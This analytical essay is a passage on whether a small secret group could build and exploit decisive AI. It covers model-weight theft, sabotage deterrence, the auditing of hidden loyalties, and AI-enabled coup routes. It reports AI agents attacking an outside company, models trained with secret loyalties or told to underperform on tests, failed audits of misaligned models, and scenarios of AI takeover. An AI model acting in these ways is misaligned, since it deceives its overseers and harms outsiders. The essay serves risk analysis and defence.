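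Meanwhile, he thinks the benefits of release will shrink, because a company that expects to reach superintelligence soon would earn far more by getting there first than by selling somewhat more of its current model.

Faster progress would widen the gap in ability between internal and public models even if the release delay stayed the same. The public waited about three and a half months for a Mythos-class model. If research ran at five times its ordinary pace, that delay would equal about 17 months of ordinary progress. If preparing a release also took twice as long, the gap would grow to nearly three years of ordinary progress. Patel worries about the two effects together because they multiply. Amodei agrees that progress has sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build AI, although the record of pretraining loss could also have a more ordinary explanation,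 a backlog at OpenAI.

The strongest reason to doubt Patel's forecast is that companies need money now. A company that stops selling its best models has to persuade investors to pay for all its chips and data centres until superintelligence arrives. Anthropic has just sold shares to the public, so it has more investors to persuade. Its treatment of Mythos shows how strong the pressure to sell is. In April the company judged the model too dangerous for general release, but two months later it released Fable 5 at less than half of Mythos Preview's price. It accepted that its filters would block some harmless requests so that it could release the model quickly and safely. If it had waited, customers could have gone to a competitor.

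But this argument shows only that companies will sell something, which could be last year's model. They could also, as some of Mills's sources suggest, keep the strongest model inside and offer products built with it. A company with a large lead could hold back a great deal and still have the best model on the market. Competition therefore limits the gap best when rivals are close, which they are not in the scenario of a decisive lead.

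Serving customers also takes up chips. Anthropic expected so much demand for Fable 5 that it planned to remove the model from its ordinary subscriptions after two weeks and charge for use separately until it had more capacity. Chips that serve customers can't be used for research, so the company gives up more by serving them as AI research becomes more valuable, which supports Patel. One argument against him is that AI agents could do much of the tedious work of release, including writing and testing the filters, so preparation might speed up along with research. Negotiations with governments and cloud providers probably would not.

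The evidence so far supports Patel's reasoning about incentives better than his forecast. Establishing a trend would require several models with known dates for both internal use and release, and only Mythos has them here. OpenAI's new safety requirements could lengthen its delays before release, but no figures are available yet. Patel proposes barring companies from using a model to build its successor until the public has had it for 90 days.

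### How many people know, and how many are in control

Neither company seems to have published how many employees can use its strongest model, but the dated cases suggest that the number varies widely. Anthropic made Mythos available for widespread internal use, and customers, government bodies and other outside testers had also tried it before April. OpenAI restricted its research model much more tightly, and says that only "a small number of OpenAI personnel" used it. Yet in the July experiments, tens of thousands of agents ran on that model and several others, so a few people can now direct more agents than Bletchley Park had staff, without knowing what those agents are doing.

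Knowing about a model does not give a person control over it. A programmer may use it every day without being able to change its training, remove its safeguards or copy its weights. Anthropic mentions in the Mythos system card that it also makes a "helpful only" version of its models, without any safeguards, during training. For a closed group, the number of people who can use such a version matters more than the number who have heard of the model. The public doesn't know how many people can use it, or how many would have to agree before one of these companies gave its strongest model a new purpose. Anthropic has begun to give outside evaluators access close to an employee's, so they may be able to ask about both.

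After the intrusion, OpenAI shut down the research model, encrypted it and removed researchers' access to it. The company is also tightening access to model weights generally. These are sensible precautions against theft and another escape, but they also mean that fewer employees can see what a dangerous model does. A closed group would need the same limited visibility to keep a project secret.

For now, many people are willing to talk. If Anthropic and OpenAI have 10,000 employees between them and 24 of these spoke to Mills, that is 2,400 per million in a single year, about ten times the highest leak rate that Grimes found and 600 times the lowest. This comparison overstates the leak rate, since some of Mills's sources worked elsewhere and none had to provide documents as proof. The sources were also vague, so Axios readers learned that much stronger models existed, but not what those models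 could do or who was using them.

### Closed groups and basements

A small group inside a company can plainly keep a model secret for a while. OpenAI had a research model that few of its staff used and that the public did not know about. It might have stayed secret for much longer if its agents had not attacked somebody who noticed. The case matches two of the scenario's four claims, since the group was small and the model was secret. It does not match the other two, because the model was not decisive and outsiders learned of it in time to respond, though Hugging Face learned of it only by being attacked.

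In this case, the people who used the model did not realise what it was doing, different teams knew different parts of what had happened, and a company with no access to the model detected the attack first. This poorly fits the usual picture of a closed group, in which insiders understand everything and outsiders nothing. A group that meant to misuse its system would presumably watch it more closely. But if the AI itself acts against its developers' wishes, keeping the group small is a disadvantage to everyone, including its members.

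A literal basement team would avoid most of the ways these secrets came out. It would have no press office to leave a draft online, no customers trying an early version, no shareholders and perhaps no rivals listening for rumours. Attacks on outsiders might still expose its system, as they did OpenAI's. The victim would then know that an AI had broken in, but perhaps not whose. Hugging Face's investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server, and OpenAI came forward, but a basement team could rent servers under a false name and keep quiet.

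These cases are also not evidence that such a team could build a decisive system, since all the models in the table came from companies with some of the largest data centres in the world.

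## Security studies and experiments on theft, sabotage and hidden loyalties

A group that keeps its system secret can still lose control of it. Someone could steal the model weights or the idea behind them. A rival could sabotage the project or pressure someone essential to it. A member could misuse the system, or the system could act against its makers. Most security research on these threats concerns companies with thousands of employees. A team of ten would be safer from some of these threats and much more exposed to others.

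### Theft of the model weights

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money devoted to a single operation. They described the protection that would probably stop each class. The resulting five security levels have become the usual way to measure security at AI companies.

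| Level | Attacker it should stop | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicate, or an insider with less money but existing access | Ten people, several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | State hacking group on a routine operation | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million |
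| 5 | One of the most capable states, on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion |

The levels rest on expert judgement because nobody can run a thousand-person state operation as a test. RAND's definition of level 5 requires only that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such attacks. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn that level into requirements for data centres. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach level 5.

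The leading American companies are only about halfway up the scale of security levels. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, the Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that security reviews placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made its assessments without access to the company's internal systems. But Anthropic's own risk report in August described sophisticated insiders, and states using previously unknown software flaws, as outside the scope of its current safeguards. Level 3 is supposed to stop insiders, so the report fits a rating just below that level. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, describes one response, which is to recruit former intelligence staff.

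Sometimes people gain access to a model without any such skill. In spring 2026, a few contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain a login key, then used models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of the breach from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The contractors did not get the weights.

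A small secret team would have no contractors. It would also be safe from distillation, in which developers train their own model on another model's answers, because outsiders could not put questions to its model. In September 2026 American agencies accused six Chinese AI firms of large-scale distillation of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

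The team could also keep its weights on machines with no internet connection, in a room where everyone would notice a stranger. But a state that found the team would far outmatch it. A routine operation in RAND's fourth class has 100 specialists, compared with the team's ten people, and a budget nearly four times the cost of the basement's chips. The team's best protection is that no state knows it exists, and it could lose that protection in a day. A closed group inside a company has its employer's security, currently around security level 3, but attackers already know which company to target.

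### Theft of the idea

An idea, such as a training method, can be harder to protect than a model's weights. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) fill a terabyte if each parameter takes up one byte. Sending that over a gigabit connection takes more than two hours, and somebody might notice. An important training method may be short enough to write in a few lines of a notebook or to memorize.

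*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's five levels to such methods. It listed 44 kinds of attack. Six of these were new to the framework, including drawing an employee into conversation and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. Twenty experts, half at a workshop in San Francisco and half remotely, judged which attacks each class of attacker could manage. They worried most about spies who work through people, and thought that even an amateur with $1,000 could succeed through exposed passwords, badly configured systems or former employees.

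Some experts with ordinary cybersecurity backgrounds doubted that soundproof rooms and shielding against stray radio signals were worth the money, but most from the intelligence world considered them essential. These are the opinions of twenty people, so they are better evidence of what to prepare for than of how often attacks succeed.

A stolen idea is useful only to a thief with the resources to apply it. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took private information about its technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. Very few people had the chips, data and engineers to use such information. But if Steven Byrnes is right that a brain-like AI could train on a gaming PC, almost anyone could use the method, and notes describing it would be worth nearly as much as the finished system. This kind of theft is therefore most serious for a project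 that could literally run in a basement, because many other people could also afford the hardware.

Keeping a team small helps security because fewer people can reveal the secret. But it also prevents the team from giving each person only part of the secret, the defence that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider central. At their highest security level, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. A large company could arrange this, though it would severely hinder its research. In a team of ten, nearly everyone has to understand nearly everything, so a spy who recruits any one of them learns most of the secret.

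### People the project cannot replace

RAND's list of attacks includes bribery, extortion, seduction and placing a spy among the job applicants. A large company can continue its work after losing a researcher to any of these, but a small team may be unable to continue even if a researcher just leaves for a better job.

Suppose a small team's project has five essential parts and only one person understands each. If each person has a 5 percent chance of becoming unavailable within a year, the chance of losing at least one part is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. If two people understand each part, and they become unavailable independently, the chance falls to about 1 percent. Adding the second person for each part reduces the risk that the project collapses but increases the risk of a leak, because a blackmailer can choose from ten people with essential knowledge instead of five.

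Coercion of a team member is worse than the loss of one because the victim stays at work and may tell nobody. A close team might notice that a colleague has changed, but it is less likely to have anyone whose job is to ask about it, or anywhere outside the team where the colleague could safely get help. If the project is illegal or has hidden its existence from the authorities, even calling the police would expose it.

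### What ten people could afford

Many of RAND's basic measures, such as encrypted disks, strong logins and training in what not to discuss, cost little. Some of the strictest measures might even be easier for ten people than for a thousand. RAND's top two security levels include a ban on outside devices in the research area, no remote work, limits on travel and, at level 5, living quarters on site. A company that imposed all this would lose many employees, but a few founders who already spend most of their time in the same building might not have to change much about how they live.

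Protections that need staff are difficult for a small team. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one guard on duty at all times takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, and keeping two on duty takes 8.4. A team of ten that guarded its own server room in pairs would have fewer than two people left to build the AI. It could hire guards, but each of them would know that the building held something valuable.

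A team this small also could not vet its members the way a government vets applicants for a security clearance, or check for itself that nobody had tampered with its chips at the factory. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that even frontier companies might need government help to reach the highest security levels. A careful team of ten could probably reach level 2 and add a few measures from each level above it. But a few level 5 measures would not give it level 5 protection, because an attacker needs only one gap.

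A secret state programme can pay for guards, vetting and shielded buildings, but running these protections takes far more people, any of whom a foreign intelligence service might recruit.

### The two-person rule

Guards and encryption do little against a team member who already has access. RAND's fourth level for protecting ideas therefore includes a rule that nobody may use the most sensitive material alone, similar to the rules for bank vaults and nuclear missile crews.

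Suppose that each of five team members is corruptible with a probability of 2 percent, independently of the others. Without the rule, the project is at risk if at least one of them is corruptible. The chance of that is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%.

With the rule, at least two must be corruptible. We subtract the case where exactly one is, which gives

1 − 0.98⁵ − 5 × 0.02 × 0.98⁴ ≈ 0.4%.

The rule cuts the risk by a factor of 25. The reduction may be larger, because two corruptible people still have to find each other, and whoever asks first takes a great risk.

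However, members of a small team often share friends, beliefs and financial interests. Suppose that in one team out of 20, the members share a motive for misusing the system, such as loyalty to a founder who wants to use it for his own ends. Each member of such a team has a 40 percent chance of being corruptible, and nobody in the other teams is corruptible. The average across all teams is still 2 percent. But the chance that somebody could act alone is 4.6 percent, and the chance that two could act together is 3.3 percent, so the rule reduces the risk by less than a third.

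| Team | At least one corruptible | At least two corruptible |
|---|---|---|
| 5 members, independent | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| 10 members, independent | 18.3% | 1.6% |
| 50 members, independent | 63.6% | 26.4% |
| 5 members, shared motive in one team out of 20 | 4.6% | 3.3% |
| 10 members, shared motive in one team out of 20 | 5.0% | 4.8% |

A small team therefore does well in the calculation as long as its members are independent, but that is the assumption that fits a small team least. The 50-member row also shows why a large organisation should restrict access to a few people even when it uses the rule.

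The second person must also actually check each request. If a colleague approves requests without reading them half the time, the risk for five independent members rises from 0.4 to about 5 percent. Such unread approvals seem quite likely when the request comes from the team's founder, who also pays the salaries. A company or a state could choose the second person from another department, with a different boss and no stake in the outcome, but a basement team has no other department to choose from.

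### Claims of espionage and sabotage

A spy with enough access to copy a system can often damage it too. The most alarming claims about this come from *America's Superintelligence Project*, which Harris and Harris spent 12 months preparing. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals, people who had run state cyberattacks, and researchers and executives at leading AI companies. They also toured data centres with former special forces operators to look for weaknesses.

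Harris and Harris concluded that the Chinese state has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American AI company. In an earlier investigation, insiders had told them that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One researcher described a running joke that his employer was the leading Chinese AI lab, because China was probably spying on everything it did. They add that China may at times know more about OpenAI's latest advances than the US government does, since American agencies are not allowed to spy on American companies. This resembles the early years of the atomic bomb project, which Soviet intelligence knew about and most of Congress did not.

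In interviews, national security professionals described how a race to superintelligence might end. An American company gets close to superintelligence. Chinese intelligence notices, copies what it needs and starts to disrupt the company's work in ways that look like bad luck. Chinese companies then finish the system. The interviewees considered this a very real possibility under the conditions of 2025. Data centres also depend on components made in China, some of which could be used for surveillance or sabotage, and replacing those suppliers would take years.

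It is hard to know how far to trust these claims. Nearly all the sources are anonymous, and Harris and Harris blacked out some passages and do not say how many interviewees agreed on each point. People who agree to talk about bad security probably have more complaints about it than their colleagues do. The public cases that Harris and Harris cite in support are more modest than the claims, and include a former Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets and a Chinese group that sent deceptive emails to OpenAI employees. Such cases show that foreign spies are interested and sometimes succeed, but not that they have the weights of every leading model. The later assessments that put companies at around level 3 make the broader claim plausible, because companies at that level could not reliably stop a state that tried.

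A small team is nearly immune to sabotage until a rival finds it, because a saboteur needs to know what to attack. Once found, it is easy to sabotage. It may have one building, one power line and one copy of its data, whereas a company with several data centres would recover from the loss of one. The team also cannot easily tell a sabotaged training run from an idea that did not work.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

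Some strategists think that the threat of sabotage could deter any state from racing to dominance. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that tries to build a superintelligence before anyone else endangers its rivals, because it could dominate them if it succeeds and they would also suffer if it lost control of the system. The rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop the project first, by secretly spoiling its training runs, by cyberattack or, in the extreme case, by bombing its data centres.

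Hendrycks and his co-authors think the leading AI powers are already in this position, because a large AI project is fairly easy to sabotage. To make the threat safer, they also want states to make clear in advance which steps would provoke which response, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough of what happens inside them.

A rival must know about a project before it can threaten to sabotage it. A gigawatt data centre is an obvious target, but a rival may never hear of a project that uses a few dozen chips in an ordinary building. A closed group falls in between, because rivals can see its employer's data centres but may not know which of them runs the important work, or whether any does. If the project is equally likely to be in any of 20 data centres and the rival dares to attack only three, the attack has a 15 percent chance of including the right one.

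Letting rivals inspect data centres would help with this, but it requires the cooperation of the state that wants to hide something. Openness can reassure states about projects they know of but cannot deter someone who has decided to work in secret. If MAIM makes open projects dangerous to run, it also gives states a reason to hide theirs.

Destroying a data centre can stop a training run, but once the model's weights exist, their owner can copy them to other sites. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training it, so a rival that learns of the project after training may be unable to stop it by bombing data centres.

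A rival may decide not to attack an AI project even if it knows about it. Hendrycks and his co-authors mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. American leaders decided against an attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. MAIM therefore works only if a rival finds the project in time and is willing to risk a war over it. This makes it most relevant to large state programmes whose existence has leaked, and almost irrelevant to a small project hidden in a basement.

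### Experiments on finding a hidden aim

If outsiders find a secret system in time, they will want to know whose interests it serves. Someone might have given it a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group, perhaps even in a coup. It might also have an aim that none of its makers intended. To test whether auditors could detect such loyalties or aims, researchers train a model to have a hidden aim and ask people who do not know the aim to discover it.

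In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit known faults in the scoring system that developers use to judge a model's answers, and not to reveal this aim. Four teams then investigated the model, and three found the aim. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without such access failed.

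A test with four human teams and one model is too small to estimate a success rate, and the teams cannot repeat it because they now know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an AI agent instead of human auditors, and 56 models instead of one. The researchers gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained each behaviour in four different ways. One behaviour was a secret loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Others included flattering the user, inventing citations and arguing against AI regulation. All the models had further training that made them less likely to disclose the behaviour.

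The agent ran on Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 and could always chat with the model it was investigating. In most trials it also had one extra tool. After a fixed amount of work, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the researchers counted the trial as a success if any guess was right. They ran 16 trials for every combination of model and tool.

The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs when it could only chat with the investigated model, and in 58 percent with the best tool. That tool used a second AI model to write many different openings for a text, had the investigated model continue them without the usual chat format, and showed the agent the results. Tools that examine the model's internal calculations helped with some models but did worse overall than the best tools that use only its text. One of them, meant to push the model towards honesty, lowered the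 success rate to 22.3 percent because models often reported faults they did not have and the agent followed the false leads.

One of the 14 behaviours resembles a secret loyalty to an organisation. The model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. An agent limited to chat rarely noticed this, since it had no reason to pose as an Anthropic researcher. When the agent had a tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model kept inventing users from Anthropic. The agent followed this clue and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

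Results also depended greatly on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2 percent on the hardest. Nobody knows which type a model with a real secret loyalty would resemble.

| Experiment | Auditors | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues, 2025 | Four human teams | Varied; one team had no training data | Three teams found the aim; the team without data failed |
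| Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026 | AI agent | Chat only | 35.5% of runs |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026 | AI agent | Chat and the best tool | 58% of runs |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026 | AI agent | Average of all tools, hardest type of model | 22.2% of runs |

The experiments may be too pessimistic, because the agent ran on a weak model by current standards and had little time. In other ways they are too easy, because the agent knew that there was something to find and had ten guesses. The researchers had also added each behaviour in a short, separate stage of training, which may leave clearer traces than an aim that develops gradually. Sheshadri and colleagues also mention another 2025 experiment, in which auditors who could only question the models could not reliably identify those that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities.

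Real audits have missed severe misalignment too. After a series of cybersecurity incidents in 2026, Anthropic admitted that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Its auditors had advantages that an outside inspector would lack, including access to the training data and the people who had trained the model, and plenty of notice that the model was coming. The company has since added tests for the behaviour it missed.

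These success rates allow a rough estimate of how much a clean audit should reassure inspectors. Suppose they seize a secret system, think there is a 10 percent chance that it has a hidden loyalty, and find none using an audit that never raises false alarms. If the audit detects 58 percent of hidden loyalties, the chance falls to about 4.5 percent. If it detects only 22 percent, the chance falls only to about 8 percent. Repeating the same audit would help less than these rates suggest, because a loyalty missed once is likely to be missed again for the same reason.

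Inspectors will find it harder to investigate a hidden loyalty when a small team trained the model. In a large company, hundreds of people may have seen some part of the training, and version control records who changed what. Ten people in a hurry may have kept few records, and the person who added the loyalty may have been the only one who understood that part of the training. Inspectors who arrive late should therefore secure the training data and logs as urgently as the weights.

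## Analyses of whether a few people could turn such a system into power

To rule a country, a group that controls a powerful AI system still needs people who will obey it or machines that can replace them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a study for the research organisation Forethought, examines how a few people might get either. It considers AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning, persuading and hacking, which was well beyond the systems of the time. The study makes no claim about how many people would want to seize power.

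### The people who could refuse

Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. In 1973 the American attorney general and his deputy refused to dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating President Nixon. The next official in line dismissed him, but the refusals became public, and Nixon resigned within a year. A refusal can be useful even when it does not stop the order, because it warns other people.

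Davidson and his co-authors think advanced AI could remove this protection. The most overt way to do this is to replace staff with AI systems that obey one leader. They imagine a government hurriedly deploying military robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. Such robots might carry out illegal orders that human soldiers would have refused.

A leader could also give AI systems a secret loyalty. In 2025 it would have been very difficult to do this unnoticed in a well-known model, because it took a lot of technical work. A chief executive whose AI systems did the research could order them to do that work. The first time would be the hardest, since other models or the remaining staff might notice. After that, loyal systems would design and check their successors, and the loyalty could pass from one generation to the next, eventually reaching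 systems that the armed forces bought.

The third risk factor is exclusive access. Rising costs, faster research at the leading company or a government merger of all projects could leave one project far ahead. Its leaders might then keep the strongest system for themselves on security grounds, since they would no longer need human researchers to work with it. They could also tell a loyal model to do badly on tests so outsiders would underestimate it.

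To estimate how many workers AI could replace, Davidson and colleagues divide a company's computing power by that of a human brain, which researchers put between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. If AI were as efficient as the brain, the largest company of 2030 could run between a million and ten billion AI workers. Twenty people with a tenth of the Colossus 2 data centre could run between 440 and 4.4 million, and the basement team with fifty accelerators could run between a fifth of a worker and 2,000. They consider the higher numbers more plausible, but the range is so wide that a closed group's AI workforce might be the size of a medium-sized firm or twice the size of the American armed forces.

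### Routes to a coup

Most of the routes that Davidson and his co-authors describe depend on weapons that AI controls.

| Route | What must already exist | Who is best placed to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed chain of command | AI-run forces that put one leader's orders above the law | Head of state or senior officer |
| Secret loyalty | AI-run forces built with the group's own models | Head of an AI company |
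| Hacking | AI-run forces that share the same software flaws | Whoever has by far the best hacking AI |
| Secret build-up of weapons | Factories and robots that need almost no human workers | Company head with a large industry, or an official who controls military purchasing |
| Ordinary coup, or gradual removal of checks on power | A political or military office | Head of state or senior officer |

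Of these routes, hacking best suits a small, secret project, because it needs little besides the AI and a network connection. But like the first two routes, it works only after an army has put AI in control of many of its weapons. A team that built its system early, before anyone else knew it was possible, might find too few such weapons to hack.

A small force can be enough to seize power. In 1967, 60 soldiers removed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, and in 1981 ten soldiers carried out a coup in Ghana. These coups worked because the rest of the army did not intervene. An AI company could not count on the army staying out. Soldiers may hesitate to fire on other soldiers, but if an executive sent a swarm of drones over the capital, it would look like an attack, and soldiers would probably not hesitate to shoot the drones down.

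Davidson and colleagues think it less plausible that a company head would start by secretly building weapons. They think it more likely that the company would first use its AI to dominate ordinary industry, and convert its factories to making weapons only when the government tried to break it up. For most of that time, the factories would be legal and visible, and only the owner's intentions would be secret.

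### The estimates of November 2026

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the forum user nonplus (2026) put the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23 percent, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that researchers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend. If the chance of both assumptions holding is 50 percent, the estimate falls to about 11.5 percent, plus whatever chance a group has of winning with AI that it only partly controls. Davidson and his co-authors think a coup using partly controlled AI might succeed for a while, until the AI took power for itself.

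The figures combine gut estimates with a simple model, whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. The model can make the numbers consistent with one another but adds no outside evidence, so nonplus gives wide ranges.

Most of the 23 percent comes from routes that involve a head of government. In one of the two largest routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. In the other, the head of a democratic government teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8 percent, roughly a third of the total. This figure is low mainly because the company's own government can see the company gaining power and is strong enough to intervene.

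The company routes most closely match a closed group. An alliance between a president and a company head would also be a closed group, but it would control an army. An autocracy could overtake its rivals through a secret state programme or entirely in the open. Neither of the two largest routes resembles a small team working in secret. Such a team would have even less money and influence than a company head, so its share of the total should be small. Its one advantage is that the government would not know whom to watch.

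That advantage matters because the 8 percent figure depends heavily on the government noticing. For example, if a government would otherwise stop four out of five attempts by company leaders, but secrecy reduced this to three out of five, twice as many attempts would succeed and the figure would rise to 16 percent. It would also rise if government agencies came to depend on one company's AI, and fall if they had their own experts inside the company.

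The order of the routes is more believable than the percentages. A head of government already has soldiers, police and the right to give them orders, while a company head would have to acquire all three. But there is no historical record to show whether the right figure for company heads is 8 percent, 2 percent or 20 percent. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but coups have been rare in mature democracies, and nobody has attempted one with a superintelligence. In *Extreme power concentration*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours ranks the problem among the most pressing in the world but acknowledges high uncertainty about its scope. A problem can deserve that ranking even if it is fairly unlikely, so the ranking is not evidence of a high probability.

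### Whether a company could overpower a state

METR's Ajeya Cotra is more worried about companies. In *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), she expects societies to need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Developers already rely on AI to find and patch software flaws as quickly as other AI systems can discover them. She thinks armies will eventually depend on it completely.

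This dependence is less dangerous while several companies sell AI of about the same quality. When Cotra wrote in June, the leading companies were within a few months of one another. But once AI does AI research, a few months can be a large gap. Davidson estimated a 40 percent chance that better software alone would bring as much progress as three ordinary years in the first four months after AI takes over this research completely. That is a ninefold speed-up in the simple model of the lead. At that speed, a company four months ahead would finish those three years of progress just as its rival began. Cotra fears that people might then have to rely entirely on Claude for protection against Claude.

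She describes two ways the company could use such a lead. It could sell its AI to the police and armed forces, which would then depend on systems loyal to the company. Or it could keep its best AI to itself and quickly develop weapons that threaten the US military. The sales would be public, and a cautious government could buy from several suppliers. The company could start the weapons programme in secret, but it would need somewhere to build the weapons.

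The government might restrict a company's AI models without waiting for an antitrust lawsuit or a new law. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models. The company shut them off for everyone until the government lifted the order on 30 June, as the political scientist Seva Gunitsky recounts in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026). The case counts against the argument of Davidson and his co-authors that a growing company could outrun its opponents because such lawsuits and laws take years. But officials knew which models to name in the order because Anthropic had announced them, and they could not have named a model that only a closed group knew about.

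### Two million soldiers

Jake Steckler, who once commanded a US Army company with attack helicopters and drones, thinks many AI researchers underestimate how hard it is to defeat an army. Steckler (2026) quotes Cotra as an example in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*. He is writing about AI that seizes power for itself, which he says would have to want power, be able to defeat or deter armed forces, and find people careless enough to let it. To win, the AI could take over existing weapons, build its own, or persuade or threaten leaders into ordering their forces to stand down.

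The American armed forces have over two million troops and about 750 bases abroad. People operate most of the forces' equipment, which is generally guarded and offline. Steckler, who was responsible for about $400 million worth of this equipment, says AI agents could have disabled almost none of it even if they had controlled the whole internet and the power grid. Someone has to switch on a small drone before it flies, and crews load the larger ones onto catapults. Armies also change slowly. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the Defense Department used eight-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019.

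Much of this applies to human groups too. The forum post *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson et al., 2025) points out that the two dangers have nearly the same structure. In both, someone develops superhuman AI, and it seizes power either for itself or for the few people who control it. A closed group's AI would be no better at starting a helicopter than a rogue AI, and replacing the army's equipment with something it could control would take just as long.

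Steckler's doubts about motive do not apply to people, since many have wanted to rule a country. The difficulty of getting an army to stand down does not apply either, at least for a president, who already has the right to give it orders. A rogue AI would have to forge those orders or frighten somebody into giving them. A company head is somewhere in between, with money and lobbyists but no authority over soldiers. Steckler also expects the world to become more alert to the dangers of AI during the years that these changes would take. That is reasonable for changes people can see, but alertness offers less protection against a system they have never heard of.

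Those who worry more about small groups answer that new weapons have often let a few people defeat many. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson gave the English longbow at Agincourt and the atomic bomb as examples. But thousands of archers fought at Agincourt, and building the bomb took well over 100,000 workers. A group of twenty would need weapons that AI could design, build and operate with almost no human help.

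In an interview published as Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), Paul Christiano gave a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, there could be superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government within a year. His forecast is about AI's abilities and leaves open whether a small group would control it. If he is right about those abilities, Steckler's examples of slow military purchasing matter much less, because such an AI might find a way to overthrow the government without the army's equipment.

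### The ruler's engineers

A group that seized power would still have to keep it. Capable subordinates are the best placed to overthrow a dictator, so many dictators appoint loyal people who are bad at their jobs. Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier argue that AI seems to offer a solution, because a ruler could use it to watch subordinates more closely or to replace them.

Neither using AI to monitor officials nor using it to replace them has worked smoothly so far. A Chinese system called Zero Trust compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. The bureaucrats it monitored objected, and local governments began to withdraw it in 2019. A ruler who replaces officials with AI still needs engineers to build, maintain and retrain it, and cannot judge their work. Gunitsky and Schneier call these engineers "digital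 praetorians", after the guards who protected Roman emperors and sometimes replaced them. They could delay a warning by a few hours or make a camera system fail on the day of a revolt, and nobody in the ruler's circle would know why.

Gunitsky adds that most autocracies cannot build leading AI systems and will have to rent them from abroad. In Abu Dhabi, the American companies OpenAI and Oracle will run a very large data centre, so the country's automated government would depend partly on the US government.

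This argument is strongest when the would-be rulers are politicians. In a closed group of engineers, the rulers and the praetorians could be the same people, and they would at least understand what their system does. They would still have to trust one another, and any of them could give the system a secret loyalty. The others might miss it, since auditors in experiments often fail to find such loyalties.

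Davidson and his co-authors would reply that AI will eventually maintain itself, so a ruler could dismiss even the engineers. Gunitsky doubts that AI will be able to do this in the foreseeable future, although he mentions a prominent AI researcher who was convinced it would happen soon. Who is right therefore depends mostly on how fast AI improves. But if a ruler did dismiss the engineers, nobody would be left who could tell the ruler whether the AI was still obeying.

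### One path from the best AI to a decisive one

The obstacles are easier to weigh in a single scenario, in which the head of a leading AI company and about twenty colleagues decide to take over the country using the company's AI and weapons of their own. First, somebody has to build an AI that is good enough. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at around 20 percent, and Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent. The AI must also do what the group wants. If both happen, six further conditions have to hold.

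| Condition | What it requires | Effect of secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | Rivals have nothing comparable for long enough | Mixed: rivals cannot copy the system, but an unsold model earns no money for chips |
| Control | The group can use the system without approval from anyone else | Easier: colleagues cannot object to what they do not know about |
| Agreement | All members go along with the plan, and nobody reports it | Easier: a small group has fewer people who might talk |
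| Force | The group obtains enough weapons, or neutralises the army's | Harder: factories need land, power, parts and suppliers |
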